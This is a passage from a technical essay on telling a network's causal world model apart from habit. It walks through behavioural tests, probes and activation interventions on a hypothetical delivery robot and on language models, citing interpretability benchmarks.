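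Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but think it matters less than it seems. They argue that a match under any translation shows how to control a network, but a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child passes the test with pictures of faces because she compares two comparisons, she should also pass it with arrows. An artificial translation is unlikely to make such predictions, because it has little to do with how the network treats unfamiliar inputs. They also note that linear translations have already helped predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task.

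This requirement is sensible, but the new inputs have to differ in kind from the training examples. Sutter and colleagues measured their matches on held-out examples, and the untrained language models still scored 100%, so testing on new sentences of the same form didn't protect against false matches. Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues found some of the necessary translations strikingly difficult to learn. That was true for one algorithm in the picture task, where the match stayed at around 50%, but not for the sentences.

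For the robot, a stricter test would fit the translation in scenes with one penalty and then use it, unchanged, with another. For example, the penalty could rise from 0.1 to 0.6 in a scene where the door is open half the time without a press. A swap that raises the forecast chance of an open door after a press from 0.5 to 1 would make the robot press at a penalty of 0.1, but should have no effect at 0.6. A translation that had only learned to produce presses would make the robot press at 0.6 too. An untrained network should fail the same test. If it passes, the success still comes from the translation rather than from anything a network learned in training.

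### Does the intervention test assume its own conclusion?

Richens and colleagues raise a more basic objection to such experiments. Researchers who claim to have found a world model this way usually edit the activations that stand for some part of the world and check for what we may call interventional consistency, meaning that the policy then behaves as if the world itself had changed. But Richens and Everitt derived a causal model from the condition that an agent behaves well after changes to the world. Richens and colleagues conclude that requiring consistency is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with", and that the argument risks being circular.

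The argument would be circular if researchers took consistency for granted, but they can measure it. That full consistency implies a causal model is then a strength of the test, because a positive result should imply the conclusion. The test must also be able to give a negative result, and it often does. Deleting probe directions from the Sudoku network had no more effect than deleting random ones, and patching the summary token in the middle layers of the counting model had no effect. Even in the Sokoban agent, steering a box at layer 1 failed in more than 40% of levels.

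The closed-door reflex also shows that the consistency researchers find in practice is much weaker than the theorem's condition. If we change the reflex's internal record of the door from "closed" to "open", it stops pressing, as it would if the door were open. It passes this test without any estimate of what a press does. Consistency for a single variable therefore neither presupposes a causal model nor establishes one. Consistency for every variable, under every combination of changes, would establish one, but no experimenter has time to check it. The usual argument is therefore weak because it generalises from a few edits, not because it is circular.

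The charge holds for some ways of running the test. Distributed alignment search optimizes its translation to make the network as consistent with the algorithm as possible. The experimenter's fitting therefore produces some of the consistency on the examples used for it, as the untrained networks show. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probes only to predict what the agent would do in ordinary levels. They did not train the probe vectors to steer the agent, so the steering was a separate result.

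An experimenter can also make the argument circular again by explaining away failures. Suppose an edit to the robot's supposed forecast has no effect. The robot may not use the forecast, or the experimenter may have edited the wrong activations. An experimenter who always chooses the second explanation and keeps looking until an edit works has assumed that the robot has the model. To avoid this, the experimenter can decide in advance which edit to make and which responses would count against the model, and run the same search on a policy known to be a reflex.

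Whether a response is consistent also depends on the policy's goal, as in the theorems about choices. A robot that pressed to get coins could reasonably keep pressing even with an edited forecast that a press won't open the door.

Richens and colleagues also object that a probe trained on labels leaves it unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or in both together. Interventions on activations can partly answer this objection, because the network acts without the probe. When Bush and colleagues added a probe's vector to the Sokoban agent's activations, the probe supplied the direction of the change, but the agent's own layers had to turn it into dozens of moves that solved the level by another route.

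## Do the tests work on systems that learn from context or can state the dependency?

A policy with frozen weights can still learn through its memory, and a language model can still learn from its prompt. The weights contain a procedure for learning, and the memory or prompt holds what the policy has learned. So if a robot with frozen weights stops pressing a switch that no longer works, it may still have learned to stop by trial and error.

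### Trial and error inside a frozen network

Suppose the robot's frozen network follows the rule "press unless the last three presses all failed to earn a delivery". After a hidden cut to the wire, the door is still open half the time, so the robot presses 14 times on average before three presses fail in a row and it stops. Its memory holds only a record of recent rewards. Another robot that also eventually stops pressing might instead have a memory that holds an estimate of what a press does to the door, which it can update from any relevant evidence.

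The experimenter can tell the two robots apart by giving them evidence about the wire and observing their first choice, before either has been rewarded or penalized for acting on that evidence. The robot that counts failures still presses because it has no new failures to count, while the robot with an estimate can already stop pressing.

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) built this separation into an early experiment in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*. In meta-reinforcement learning, a network trains on a large family of tasks, each requiring some learning of its own, so ordinary reward training shapes the weights into a procedure for learning new tasks. Each episode in the experiment had a new causal graph over five numerical variables, one of them hidden. Every possible link had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, and each variable equalled the weighted sum of its causes plus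 a little noise.

On each of the first four steps, the network could set a visible variable to 5 and see how the others changed. The environment then set one variable to −5, and the network had to pick the variable with the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked. The first four steps gave no reward except a penalty for taking actions that belonged to the last step. After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 408 graphs it had never seen.

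The network had not yet been rewarded for any answer in a new graph, so trial and error can't explain a good first answer. It also couldn't repeat a remembered result, because it had only seen variables set to 5, and the question used a different value. But it could still answer well by picking whichever variable fell furthest when the variable in the question was set to 5. This rule requires remembering the effect of each action, but it doesn't require the graph.

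Another version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. The network chose a variable and saw a sample in which that variable happened to be 5, but it couldn't set any values itself. Suppose A has no causes and is the only cause of B, with a weight of −1. A sample in which B happens to be −5 is evidence that A is about 2.5, but setting B to −5 leaves A near 0. A network that only reversed the signs of what it had seen would therefore overrate A.

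Dasgupta and colleagues calculated the best reward possible from correlations alone, and the network beat it. It did so only when the variable set at the end had a cause, which is also the only case in which observing a variable and setting it have different implications. Reward shaped the network's general procedure, but in each new graph that procedure estimated what an intervention would do. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) likewise concludes that model-based reasoning can emerge inside such networks if it helps with the tasks, even when the training method is purely model-free.

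The distinction between seeing and doing also matters for agents that learn from records of what others did. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) proves that if a hidden factor influences both the recorded actions and their outcomes, even the best predictor of the records can make errors once the agent acts, and more records of the same kind don't remove them. For example, a caretaker might press the robot's switch only on days when a colleague opens the door by hand. An agent that read the caretaker's log could predict it perfectly and still wrongly expect the switch to open the door.

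### Correct predictions and correct mechanisms

A language-model agent can also write down the dependency it has inferred, so an experimenter can compare its statements with its answers. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts such agents in a simulated laboratory where a crystal's resonance frequency depends on properties such as its temperature and conductivity. The agent reads earlier measurements, runs a limited number of experiments on one crystal, and then predicts the frequency of a second crystal from its other properties. The same hidden equations govern both crystals, and CausaLab draws new ones for every episode so that the agent can't recall them from its training text. At each step, the agent writes a hypothesis in a fixed format, with a list of causal links and an equation for the frequency.

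Yang and colleagues score the hypothesis separately from the prediction. They use F1, which combines precision (the share of stated links that are real) with recall (the share of real links that the agent stated) and equals 1 if both are perfect. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2-high, and Qwen3.5 with and without extended reasoning, on graphs of three to seven variables. GPT-5.2-high did best overall, and these are some of its results:

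| Variables | Earlier records | Experiments allowed | Correct predictions | F1, all links | F1, frequency coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 92% | 0.471 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 0.799 | 0.959 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 0.317 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 96% | 0.960 | 0.992 |

With six variables and no experiments, the agent predicted well but recovered less than half of the structure by this measure. Yang and colleagues present this as a gap between prediction and causal understanding, but the detailed scores suggest a narrower reading. The agent's precision was 1.000 and its recall was 0.316, so it stated only real links but left out about two thirds of them. It found all the causes of the frequency and their coefficients. The missing links were between the other properties. The task didn't require them because the agent could see all of those properties on the second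 crystal.

The agent therefore had the right law for the frequency, but its stated hypothesis couldn't predict what would happen if a higher temperature changed the conductivity. The robot would be in a similar position if it knew that an open door allows a delivery but not what opens the door.

In the runs with four variables and no earlier records, the agent predicted every frequency correctly, but its written equations scored only about a third. It must often have calculated its answers from something other than the hypothesis the researchers scored, perhaps from working elsewhere in its reasoning. A blank hypothesis would also score badly, so the scores may be low partly because the agent didn't write everything down.

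An agent can also identify the right causes and still predict badly. When the researchers replaced linear equations with quadratic ones on the same four-variable graphs, GPT-5-mini's share of correct predictions fell from 48% to 24%. The links it stated were about as precise as before, but its F1 for the coefficients fell from 0.589 to 0.251. In a separate test, the researchers gave it informative experiments instead of letting it choose its own. Its share of correct predictions rose from 48% to 90%, while its F1 for all links fell from 0.793 to 0.728. Newer models would probably score higher on both predictions and links, but an experimenter would still need to measure both.

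### What a frozen model holds and what it answers

In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine what a system has kept about its environment once learning stops. They freeze its internal state and ask which variable an action directly changes, under what conditions, to what value and after what delay. A system has causal retention if its frozen state is enough to answer such questions, even if its task never required the answers.

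Reward alone may not reveal how an action produces its effect. Suppose a switch drives a door directly in one building, but in another it releases a weight that pulls the door open. If only the door affects the reward, any given policy earns the same reward in both buildings. When the buildings are equally likely, no one can use rewards alone to identify with better than 50% accuracy what the switch moves directly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit also applies to any internal state a learner builds from those rewards. A wrong answer about what the switch moves directly is therefore poor evidence of habit, since a perfect learner could also get it wrong. The experimenter should ask about differences that the training data could have revealed.

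They also tested the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with its weights frozen. Each prompt gave a record of controlled interventions and then a yes-or-no question about an action's direct target or delay. The researchers trained decoders (probes, in the terms used so far) to read the answer from the model's last layer, using 12 families of mechanisms, and tested them on six others. They compared the decoders with the model's own preference for "yes" or "no", and with a control that saw only the wording of the question:

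| Source of the answer | Original kind of mechanism | Renamed variables and actions | Changed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question alone | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 |
| Model's own yes-or-no preference | 0.653 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Linear decoder | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |
| Non-linear decoder | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.250 |

The scores are balanced accuracies, which give "yes" and "no" cases equal weight where a test contains both. On the original kind of mechanism, the linear decoder scored 0.958 and the model's own answers scored 0.653. So the activations held information that the model did not use well in its answers, much like the robot that did not use its forecasts.

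But the control scored 0.736 without seeing any record of the interventions, so part of the decoder's success may come from the wording. The control also got every changed-delay question wrong, which suggests the wording favoured the old delay. The decoders may have relied on similar cues, since they also did much worse on these questions. A simple rule that compared the paired trials found every changed delay, so the prompts contained the answers.

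In another experiment, the same language model chose which interventions to try over 100 steps in a more complicated environment. A separate memory recorded the causal links that its trials seemed to show. When the memory accepted every proposed link, the F1 score for matching actions to the variables they affect was 0.196, and a prompt about causes lowered it to 0.163. When the memory accepted only links that controlled comparisons supported, F1 rose to 0.678 or 0.727, depending on the version.

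The gap between 0.163 and the decoder's 0.958 is not good evidence that the model knew far more than it proposed, because the two scores come from different tasks and use different measures. The 0.163 is also low partly because the memory accepted almost anything. Two planners without a language model scored 0.680 and 0.697 with the stricter memory, so most of the improvement seems to come from the filter. It is fairer to compare the decoder with the model's yes-or-no answers, which concern the same prompts.

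### Good orbits and bad forces

A network's prior knowledge should also affect how it learns something new. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravity needs only a few measurements of force to work out the rest. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. The probe tests whether a trained network, given small new datasets that depend on a proposed world model, extends them in a way consistent with that model.

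A network with 109 million parameters, trained on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems, predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). It was then fine-tuned to predict the force on each planet. Given 1% of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the others badly.

After fine-tuning the model on a larger set of solar systems, the researchers searched for formulas that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula in each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were good enough to recover it.

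Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so this test has the same weakness as continued training in the robot's building. A network can also fail the test despite having learned something useful. Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on networks trained to predict moves in Othello. On the measure of whether a learner treats identical boards alike, a trained transformer scored 0.703, and the same design starting from random weights scored 0.708. But when both were fine-tuned to predict which colour had more pieces, the trained network reached 95.6% accuracy and the randomly initialised one 75.4%. The trained networks tended to group boards that allowed the same legal moves, which is the information their original task required.

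The failure with orbits also depends on how the researchers built the network. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that it had learned this only roughly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training. With a long window of past positions, their network fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler had done. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the forces.

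Editing the prompt could help separate these two kinds of model without fine-tuning. Suppose something knocks a planet onto a new path, and the prompt includes its next few positions. A network that calculates forces from recent positions should follow the new path almost at once. One that fits a single ellipse to the whole history should predict the wrong positions, because most of that history belongs to the old orbit.

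### Telling a model about a change

An experimenter can easily tell a language model that a mechanism has changed, by writing "the wire to the door has been cut", and check that the model can repeat it. Ward and colleagues used prompts in this way with GPT-4. Telling the model about the change avoids the problem of edits that a frozen policy can't detect, but it introduces another explanation for success. Training text contains many sentences that link cut wires with dead switches, so a model could answer "don't press" from that association alone, without estimating what this particular press would do.

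*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reviews experiments in which models used such shortcuts. In some, fine-tuned models answered causal questions accurately until researchers renamed the variables. In others, models relied on the order in which a story mentioned events. Renaming is a useful control because it doesn't change the causal structure, but a model could still rely on a familiar sentence pattern with new names in it.

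A stricter control uses similar words to describe different mechanisms. In one building, the wire carries power from the switch to the door, so cutting it makes a press useless. In another, the wire powers a lock that disables the switch, so cutting it makes the switch work. Each prompt explains the wiring and then gives the same notice that somebody has cut the wire. A robot that follows the usual association between a cut wire and a useless switch will stop pressing in both buildings, but one that works out the effect of the cut should press in the second.

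The experimenter can also give the agent measurements without stating the conclusion they support. CausaLab does this, and it uses random equations so that the agent can't repeat a well-known causal story. This makes the test harder in a way unrelated to habit, because the agent has to discover the change as well as act on it. If the agent fails, the experimenter can state the mechanism and repeat the test. Success on the second test would suggest that the agent had failed to discover the change.

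### Does the statement drive the action?

An agent that correctly explains why it presses the switch may still be pressing it out of habit. The prompt could produce the explanation and the press separately, so the two would match even though neither affects the other. An agent's statements and actions can also conflict, as when the language agent wrote that two phones belonged in the safe and then put one in a drawer.

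Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had probably read Newton's law many times. They gave the models a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may not have recognised that the law applied. A control that named the quantity would show whether they could use the law once they knew it was relevant. Song and Cai found that causal knowledge helped language agents when it was presented in a way that let them use the relevant dependency as they made a decision.

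To find out whether a statement affects an action, the experimenter has to change the statement and leave everything else alone. Suppose an agent in a laboratory like CausaLab has two records. The frequency was 50 when temperature and conductivity were both 10, and 80 when both were 20. The agent writes:

frequency = 20 + 2 × temperature + 1 × conductivity.

This equation fits both records, but so does the equation with the coefficients 2 and 1 exchanged. For a new crystal with temperature 30 and conductivity 40, the original equation gives 120 and the altered one gives 130. The experimenter lets the agent write its equation, replaces it with the altered one, and lets the agent continue. If the agent predicts 130, the written equation affected the answer, but if it predicts 120, the agent calculated the answer from something else. The agent can't detect the replacement by checking the records,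 because both equations fit them.

Yang and colleagues came closer to this by requiring GPT-5-mini, before answering, to check its hypothesis against the data it had collected. Its prediction accuracy on four-variable graphs rose from 48% to 60%. This suggests that better hypotheses led to better answers, but the check also made the model look at the data again, which could have helped by itself.

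The same replacement works for the robot's switch. If the robot writes "pressing opens the door", the experimenter changes "opens" to "closes". The robot should then stop pressing if its goal is an open door, and start pressing if its goal is a shut one. The test needs both goals because a robot that simply leaves the switch alone when it reads "closes" would pass with the first goal and fail with the second. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should not change what the robot does with either goal.

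The replacement only works if the agent writes its statement before it acts. A later explanation can't have caused the action, although the same internal estimate may have produced both. To test for such an estimate, the experimenter has to change the activations that seem to carry it, then compare the robot's next press with what it says a press will do. If only the explanation changes, those activations affect what the robot says about the switch, but there is no evidence that they affect whether it presses.

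## Which tests separate a model from a habit in one worked case?

Suppose an experimenter sees the delivery robot press the switch in its usual building and wants to know why. As before, a press subtracts 0.1 from the robot's reward, a delivery adds 1, and the door is open half the time without a press. The robot can see the cable through its camera, and a display now shows the reward for the next delivery. The effect of the switch is the chance of an open door after a press minus the chance without one, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with an intact cable and 0 with a severed one. The robot trained with both.

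At least five policies could explain the pressing:

- The always-press policy presses whatever it sees.
- The familiar-switch policy presses if the switch looks like the ones in training.
- The stored-response policy has an entry for each kind of cable it met in training. It presses if the cable is sound and doesn't press if the cable is severed.
- The running-average policy remembers the average reward after its recent presses. It presses while this average is above 0.5, which is what not pressing earned in training.
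- The model policy estimates the switch's effect from the cable and from what earlier presses did. It multiplies the effect by the value of the delivery and presses if the result is above 0.1.

The table shows what to expect from each policy. The weights stay frozen in every test except retraining, and the predictions assume each policy contains only what its rule needs.

| Test | Always press | Familiar switch | Stored responses | Running average | Model |
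|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with a dead wire | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Hidden cut, first choice | Presses | Presses | Presses | Presses | Presses |
| Hidden cut, after many presses | Presses | Presses | Presses | Stops | Stops |
| Cable severed in view, first choice | Presses | Presses | Doesn't press | Presses | Doesn't press |
| Switch repainted | Presses | Doesn't press | Presses | Presses | Presses |
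| Delivery made worthless, first choice | Presses | Presses | Presses | Presses | Doesn't press |
| Probe for the wiring | Chance | Chance | Succeeds | Succeeds after enough presses | Succeeds |
| Internal record of the wiring changed to "severed" | No effect | No effect | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Retraining separates none of them, since it replaces the policy.

A hidden cut doesn't affect any policy's first choice, but it does show which policies learn from their memory. Suppose the running average starts at 0.9 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward. A failed delivery after a press gives −0.1, so five failures in a row bring the average down to 0.49 and the robot stops pressing. The model also stops, because the failures lower its estimate of the effect. The other three policies keep pressing because nothing they respond to has changed.

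If the robot sees the severed cable before pressing, a robot that relies on its running average of reward will still press, because that average is still 0.9, while a robot that uses a model of the wire won't. This condition therefore tests whether the robot has learned about the wire or only from reward.

Repainting the switch is the only test in the table that distinguishes the familiar-switch policy from the always-press policy. An experimenter could easily leave it out because it doesn't involve the door.

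The probe and the activation intervention only partly separate a model from a habit. After enough presses, the running average is near 0.9 in buildings with a working wire and near 0.4 in buildings with a dead one, so a probe can use it to tell whether the wire works. But the average would also fall if deliveries lost their value, so it isn't a separate estimate of what a press does. Lowering the average by hand stops the robot, just as changing the stored-response policy's record of the cable does. Three policies therefore pass the intervention test, but only one is a model. The two "chance" results are the least certain predictions in the table, because a real network with a camera may hold information about the cable that it never uses.

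Repainting, a visible cut and a long series of presses after a hidden cut are together enough to distinguish the five policies. But a policy that combines two habits can match the model in all three tests, if it looks up the cable in its list, keeps a running average, and presses only when both favour pressing. Devaluation would still distinguish it from the model, unless training had also included worthless deliveries.

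### Why new combinations are needed

Suppose training did include cancelled orders, for which the display showed a value of 0. The stored-response policy could then have an extra entry, "don't press if the order is cancelled", and it would pass the devaluation test.

Suppose the robot had also met worn cables, which work one time in five. The door is closed half the time, so a press raises the chance of an open door from 0.5 to 0.6, an effect of 0.1. The robot met these cables only during urgent deliveries worth 2, so its list has the entry "press if the cable is worn". The experimenter can now choose combinations that it has never met:

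| Value of delivery | Cable | Effect | Value × effect | Best choice | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | 0.5 | 0.5 | Press | Yes |
| 2 | Worn | 0.1 | 0.2 | Press | Yes |
| 1 | Severed | 0 | 0 | Don't press | Yes |
| 0 | Sound | 0.5 | 0 | Don't press | Yes |
| 0.5 | Sound | 0.5 | 0.25 | Press | No |
| 0.5 | Worn | 0.1 | 0.05 | Don't press | No |

The list has no entry for a delivery worth 0.5. If the policy falls back on its entries for the cable, it presses in both new cases and gets the worn cable wrong. If it treats every low-value delivery like a cancelled order, it presses in neither case and gets the sound cable wrong. The model gets both right because it weighs the value against the effect. The experimenter needs both cases because one of these two simple rules would pass if only one case were tested.

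Wider training could again produce a habit that passes. If the robot had trained on each cable with many different delivery values, it could have learned to press whenever the delivery is worth more than 0.2 with a sound cable, or more than 1 with a worn cable. These cut-offs give the right answer for every delivery value. Each is the penalty divided by the effect of a press (0.1/0.5 and 0.1/0.1), so it combines information about the effect with information about the penalty. The experimenter can expose the cut-offs by raising the penalty to 0.3. With a sound cable and a delivery worth 0.5, pressing gains 0.25 but incurs a penalty of 0.3. A policy that uses the model stops pressing, but the policy with cut-offs still presses because 0.5 is more than 0.2.

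### Can a large enough table pass any finite test?

Three cables, ten values and ten penalties give 300 combinations. A list with the correct answer for each combination would pass any test drawn from them, and a longer list would pass a test with more combinations. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar general argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*.

Block imagines a list of every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. The list is enormous but finite. When somebody types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking when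 they wrote the list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

The argument also covers robots. If a robot's camera produces pictures made of a fixed number of black or white dots, only finitely many sequences of pictures can occur in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a response to each. So for any finite series of tests at the switch, some list of responses would pass.

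Block considers the objection that such lists are too big to exist. In the version he considers, an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition.

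Someone testing an actual robot, though, can appeal to physical limits, because they aren't defending a definition. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a memorizing machine could sustain a conversation. He estimates that speech carries about 17 bits per second, at 200 words a minute and 5 bits per word, so each extra second multiplies the number of conversations to store by about 100,000. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (an extremely small unit of space), would cover about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times older and larger would add less than a second. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store reduces the limit to about 27 seconds, and a store one mile in radius with a more realistic density would cover less than 6.

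Shieber (2006) had already proposed treating a passed test as statistical rather than logical proof, given weak assumptions about what anyone could build. This approach suits the robot. Suppose its list covers 10% of the possible combinations and it guesses on the rest, with an even chance of being right. It then has a 55% chance of getting a randomly chosen combination right and about a 1 in 150,000 chance of getting 20 in a row right. But a crude rule may do much better than guessing, and one that is right 90% of the time would get 20 in a row right about 12% of the time. The experimenter should therefore include plenty of combinations on which the simple rules fail.

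Another objection is that the programmers must know in advance how long the conversation will be. Block replies that people can't converse forever either. For the robot, held-out combinations matter more than the length of the test. Somebody might also amend the definition of intelligence to require sensible replies without an exponentially growing search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. He is right, but the concession doesn't weaken the experimenter's argument from size, which uses behaviour as evidence about what happens inside the robot.

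A more practical weakness of the argument is that it rules out lists of whole situations but not short lists that the policy reuses. A corridor with 20 doors and three kinds of cable has 3²⁰ possible layouts, about 3.5 billion. If the value and penalty are fixed, a robot that deals with one door at a time needs only three stored responses to handle every layout. So a test with billions of layouts may contain only three different problems. The relevant count is the number of combinations that matter for a single choice.

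The model may also use a list, storing the effects 0.5, 0.1 and 0 for the three cables and looking up the one it needs. But its entries are effects, which it can combine with any value and any penalty, whereas the stored-response policy's entries are actions.

### Tests on networks with known workings

Running the tests on networks whose contents are already known would help show whether the tests give the right answer. Krueger and colleagues' one-parameter learners can serve as negative examples because they are too small to contain a model, but they are also too simple to test a probe or an activation intervention rigorously. Checking those two methods requires larger networks built to a known design.

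*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The compiled network first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks. Each variable has its own place in the network, so an experimenter knows where a probe should find it and what should happen after an edit. Some parts of these networks are lookup tables, which is another reason not to treat a stored list as the opposite of an algorithm.

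Even with a complete set of weights, recovering the original program is difficult. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained another network to reconstruct programs from Tracr weights. More than 70% of the reconstructed programs computed the right function, but only a little over 30% matched the originals exactly. Some of the differences may be trivial, but a description can evidently predict everything a network does without matching the program the network was compiled from.

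Tracr's networks also differ from ordinary ones in that most of their weights are zero and their variables don't share space. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers for *InterpBench*, each following a known circuit, which is the set of components and connections that does a particular job. During training, they swapped activations between inputs, rewarding the network for responding as the intended program would and penalising it if a swap outside the circuit changed the answer. Without this penalty, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output, even though those inside it passed every swap. Similarly, an edit to the robot's forecast could have exactly the predicted result while another part of the network also affects whether it presses.

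Gupta and colleagues then tried five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did well. Edge attribution patching, which saves time by estimating the same effects from gradients, did badly, but a refined version that uses several gradients per connection was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The gradients in these networks were very small, which may be why the basic version missed connections that mattered. An experimenter who used the basic version on the robot might wrongly conclude that a forecast had no influence.

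Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, matched the accuracy of the leading intervention methods on this benchmark without intervening, by looking for sparse statistical relations between activations. The benchmark may favor this method, because each network does only one small task and so probably holds less unused information than a network controlling a robot with a camera would.

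Scores based on interventions can also rank the wrong circuit higher. To score a proposed circuit, researchers usually replace the signals from the rest of the network with signals from another input, average signals or zeros, then check whether the output stays the same. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, altered the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks to make many circuits of equal size, then compared them in pairs. They measured how often the circuit that was worse at reproducing the network's answers on new inputs got the better intervention score. Depending on the task, this happened in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs with signals from other inputs and in 8.4% to 70.2% with zeros.

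Geng and colleagues blame the unnatural signals that the remaining components receive. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking was correct in 96. They judged which circuit was better by measuring behaviour with signals swapped in from other inputs, so the result isn't a direct comparison with the known mechanism. Still, Gupta and colleagues had also found that replacing signals with zeros made components outside the circuit look important, while replacing them with averages did not. The robot's experimenter should replace a forecast with one from another real scene rather than set it to zero.

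### A swap that works on an unused variable

*Parasite Features* gives a more worrying example of a false positive from the kind of swap that researchers use to match a network to an algorithm. It describes a hypothetical language model with one added neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. Nothing in the model reads this neuron. Yet a swap along a direction halfway between the neuron and the model's direction for singular and plural verbs makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

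The same thing could happen with the always-press policy. Suppose its network contains an unused record of the cable, w, which is 1 for a sound cable and −1 for a severed one. The robot presses when a second number, s, is positive, and s is always 0.5. An experimenter who doesn't know this swaps the sum w + s between two scenes. The sum is 1.5 with a sound cable and −0.5 with a severed one. In the sound-cable scene, the swap lowers the sum by 2 by taking 1 from each number, which leaves w = 0 and s = −0.5. The robot stops pressing, as it would if the policy used w to decide whether to press.

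Changing w alone or deleting it exposes the mistake, because neither has any effect. *Parasite Features* applied the deletion check to Llama-3.1-8B, which answers two-digit additions with 99.1% accuracy. A slightly flexible linear translation had found a variable that seemed to record whether to carry a one, and swapping it changed the model's answers as expected. Deleting the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after deleting random dimensions. The model therefore barely depended on the variable, even though swapping it could control the answer. The deletion check isn't perfect, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

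*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares ways of finding variables in language models. Distributed alignment search, which learns where to swap activations, did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons. But a method that learns to make swaps succeed can also find a variable the model doesn't use, so its high scores need to be checked with a deletion test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also found a better method than sparse autoencoders, using networks whose true components are known by construction. Transcoders, which learn to compute a layer's output from its input, produced components about 53% more similar to the true ones than sparse autoencoders did.

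In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on symbols from a process with four hidden states. Because the process is known exactly, one can calculate the best possible estimate of the current state and test whether a probe recovers it. Probes recovered this estimate about as well from untrained transformers as from trained ones, where R² was 0.925 when the symbols made the states easy to identify and 0.777 when they made it hard.

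X also replaced activations with ones from other sequences. In the easy condition, activations from a different state changed the output much more than activations from the same state (a gap of 0.227 on the measure used). In the hard condition, the gap was only 0.002. But all the states produce similar symbols in the hard condition, so even a network that used its estimate perfectly would change its predictions very little. The small gap is therefore not evidence that the network ignored the information that the probe could read.

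None of these networks chooses actions whose effects it has to predict, so these checks cover the internal tests but not the whole comparison in the robot's building. A better check would be to build networks that follow the five policies at the switch, give them to a team that doesn't know which is which, and count the team's mistakes.

### An order of testing

For a robot of unknown design, the tests could go in this order:

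1. Retrain copies of the robot with a dead wire, to confirm that the door is what makes pressing worthwhile.
2. Freeze the original weights. Check that the robot can tell the cables apart, read the display and walk past a switch.
3. Repaint the switch and sever a cable that leads elsewhere. The robot should keep pressing.
4. Sever the door's cable in view and, separately, make the delivery worthless. Count only the first choice, and reset the robot's memory after each trial.
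5. Try new combinations of cable, value and penalty, including those on which the simpler rules fail.
6. Cut the wire out of sight and let the robot press repeatedly, to find out whether it learns from failure.
7. Train a probe for the switch's effect, and compare it with probes on the camera image and on an untrained network.
8. Change the internal estimate of the effect, using values from real scenes, and repeat the new combinations. Then delete the estimate and see whether ordinary choices get worse.

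The behavioural tests come first because they are easy to run and can rule out most habits. But the experimenter should still probe a robot that fails them, since it may encode forecasts that it doesn't use. The experimenter should also reserve some combinations for the last step and never use them to fit a probe or a translation.

The last step repeats the new combinations because testing an edit at a single delivery value can't distinguish an effect from a stored response. If the experimenter changes the internal record from a sound cable to a worn one, the policy with a model should keep pressing for a delivery worth 2 but stop for one worth 0.5. The stored-response policy should keep pressing for both.

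The main errors, and the checks that catch them, are these:

| Misleading result | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
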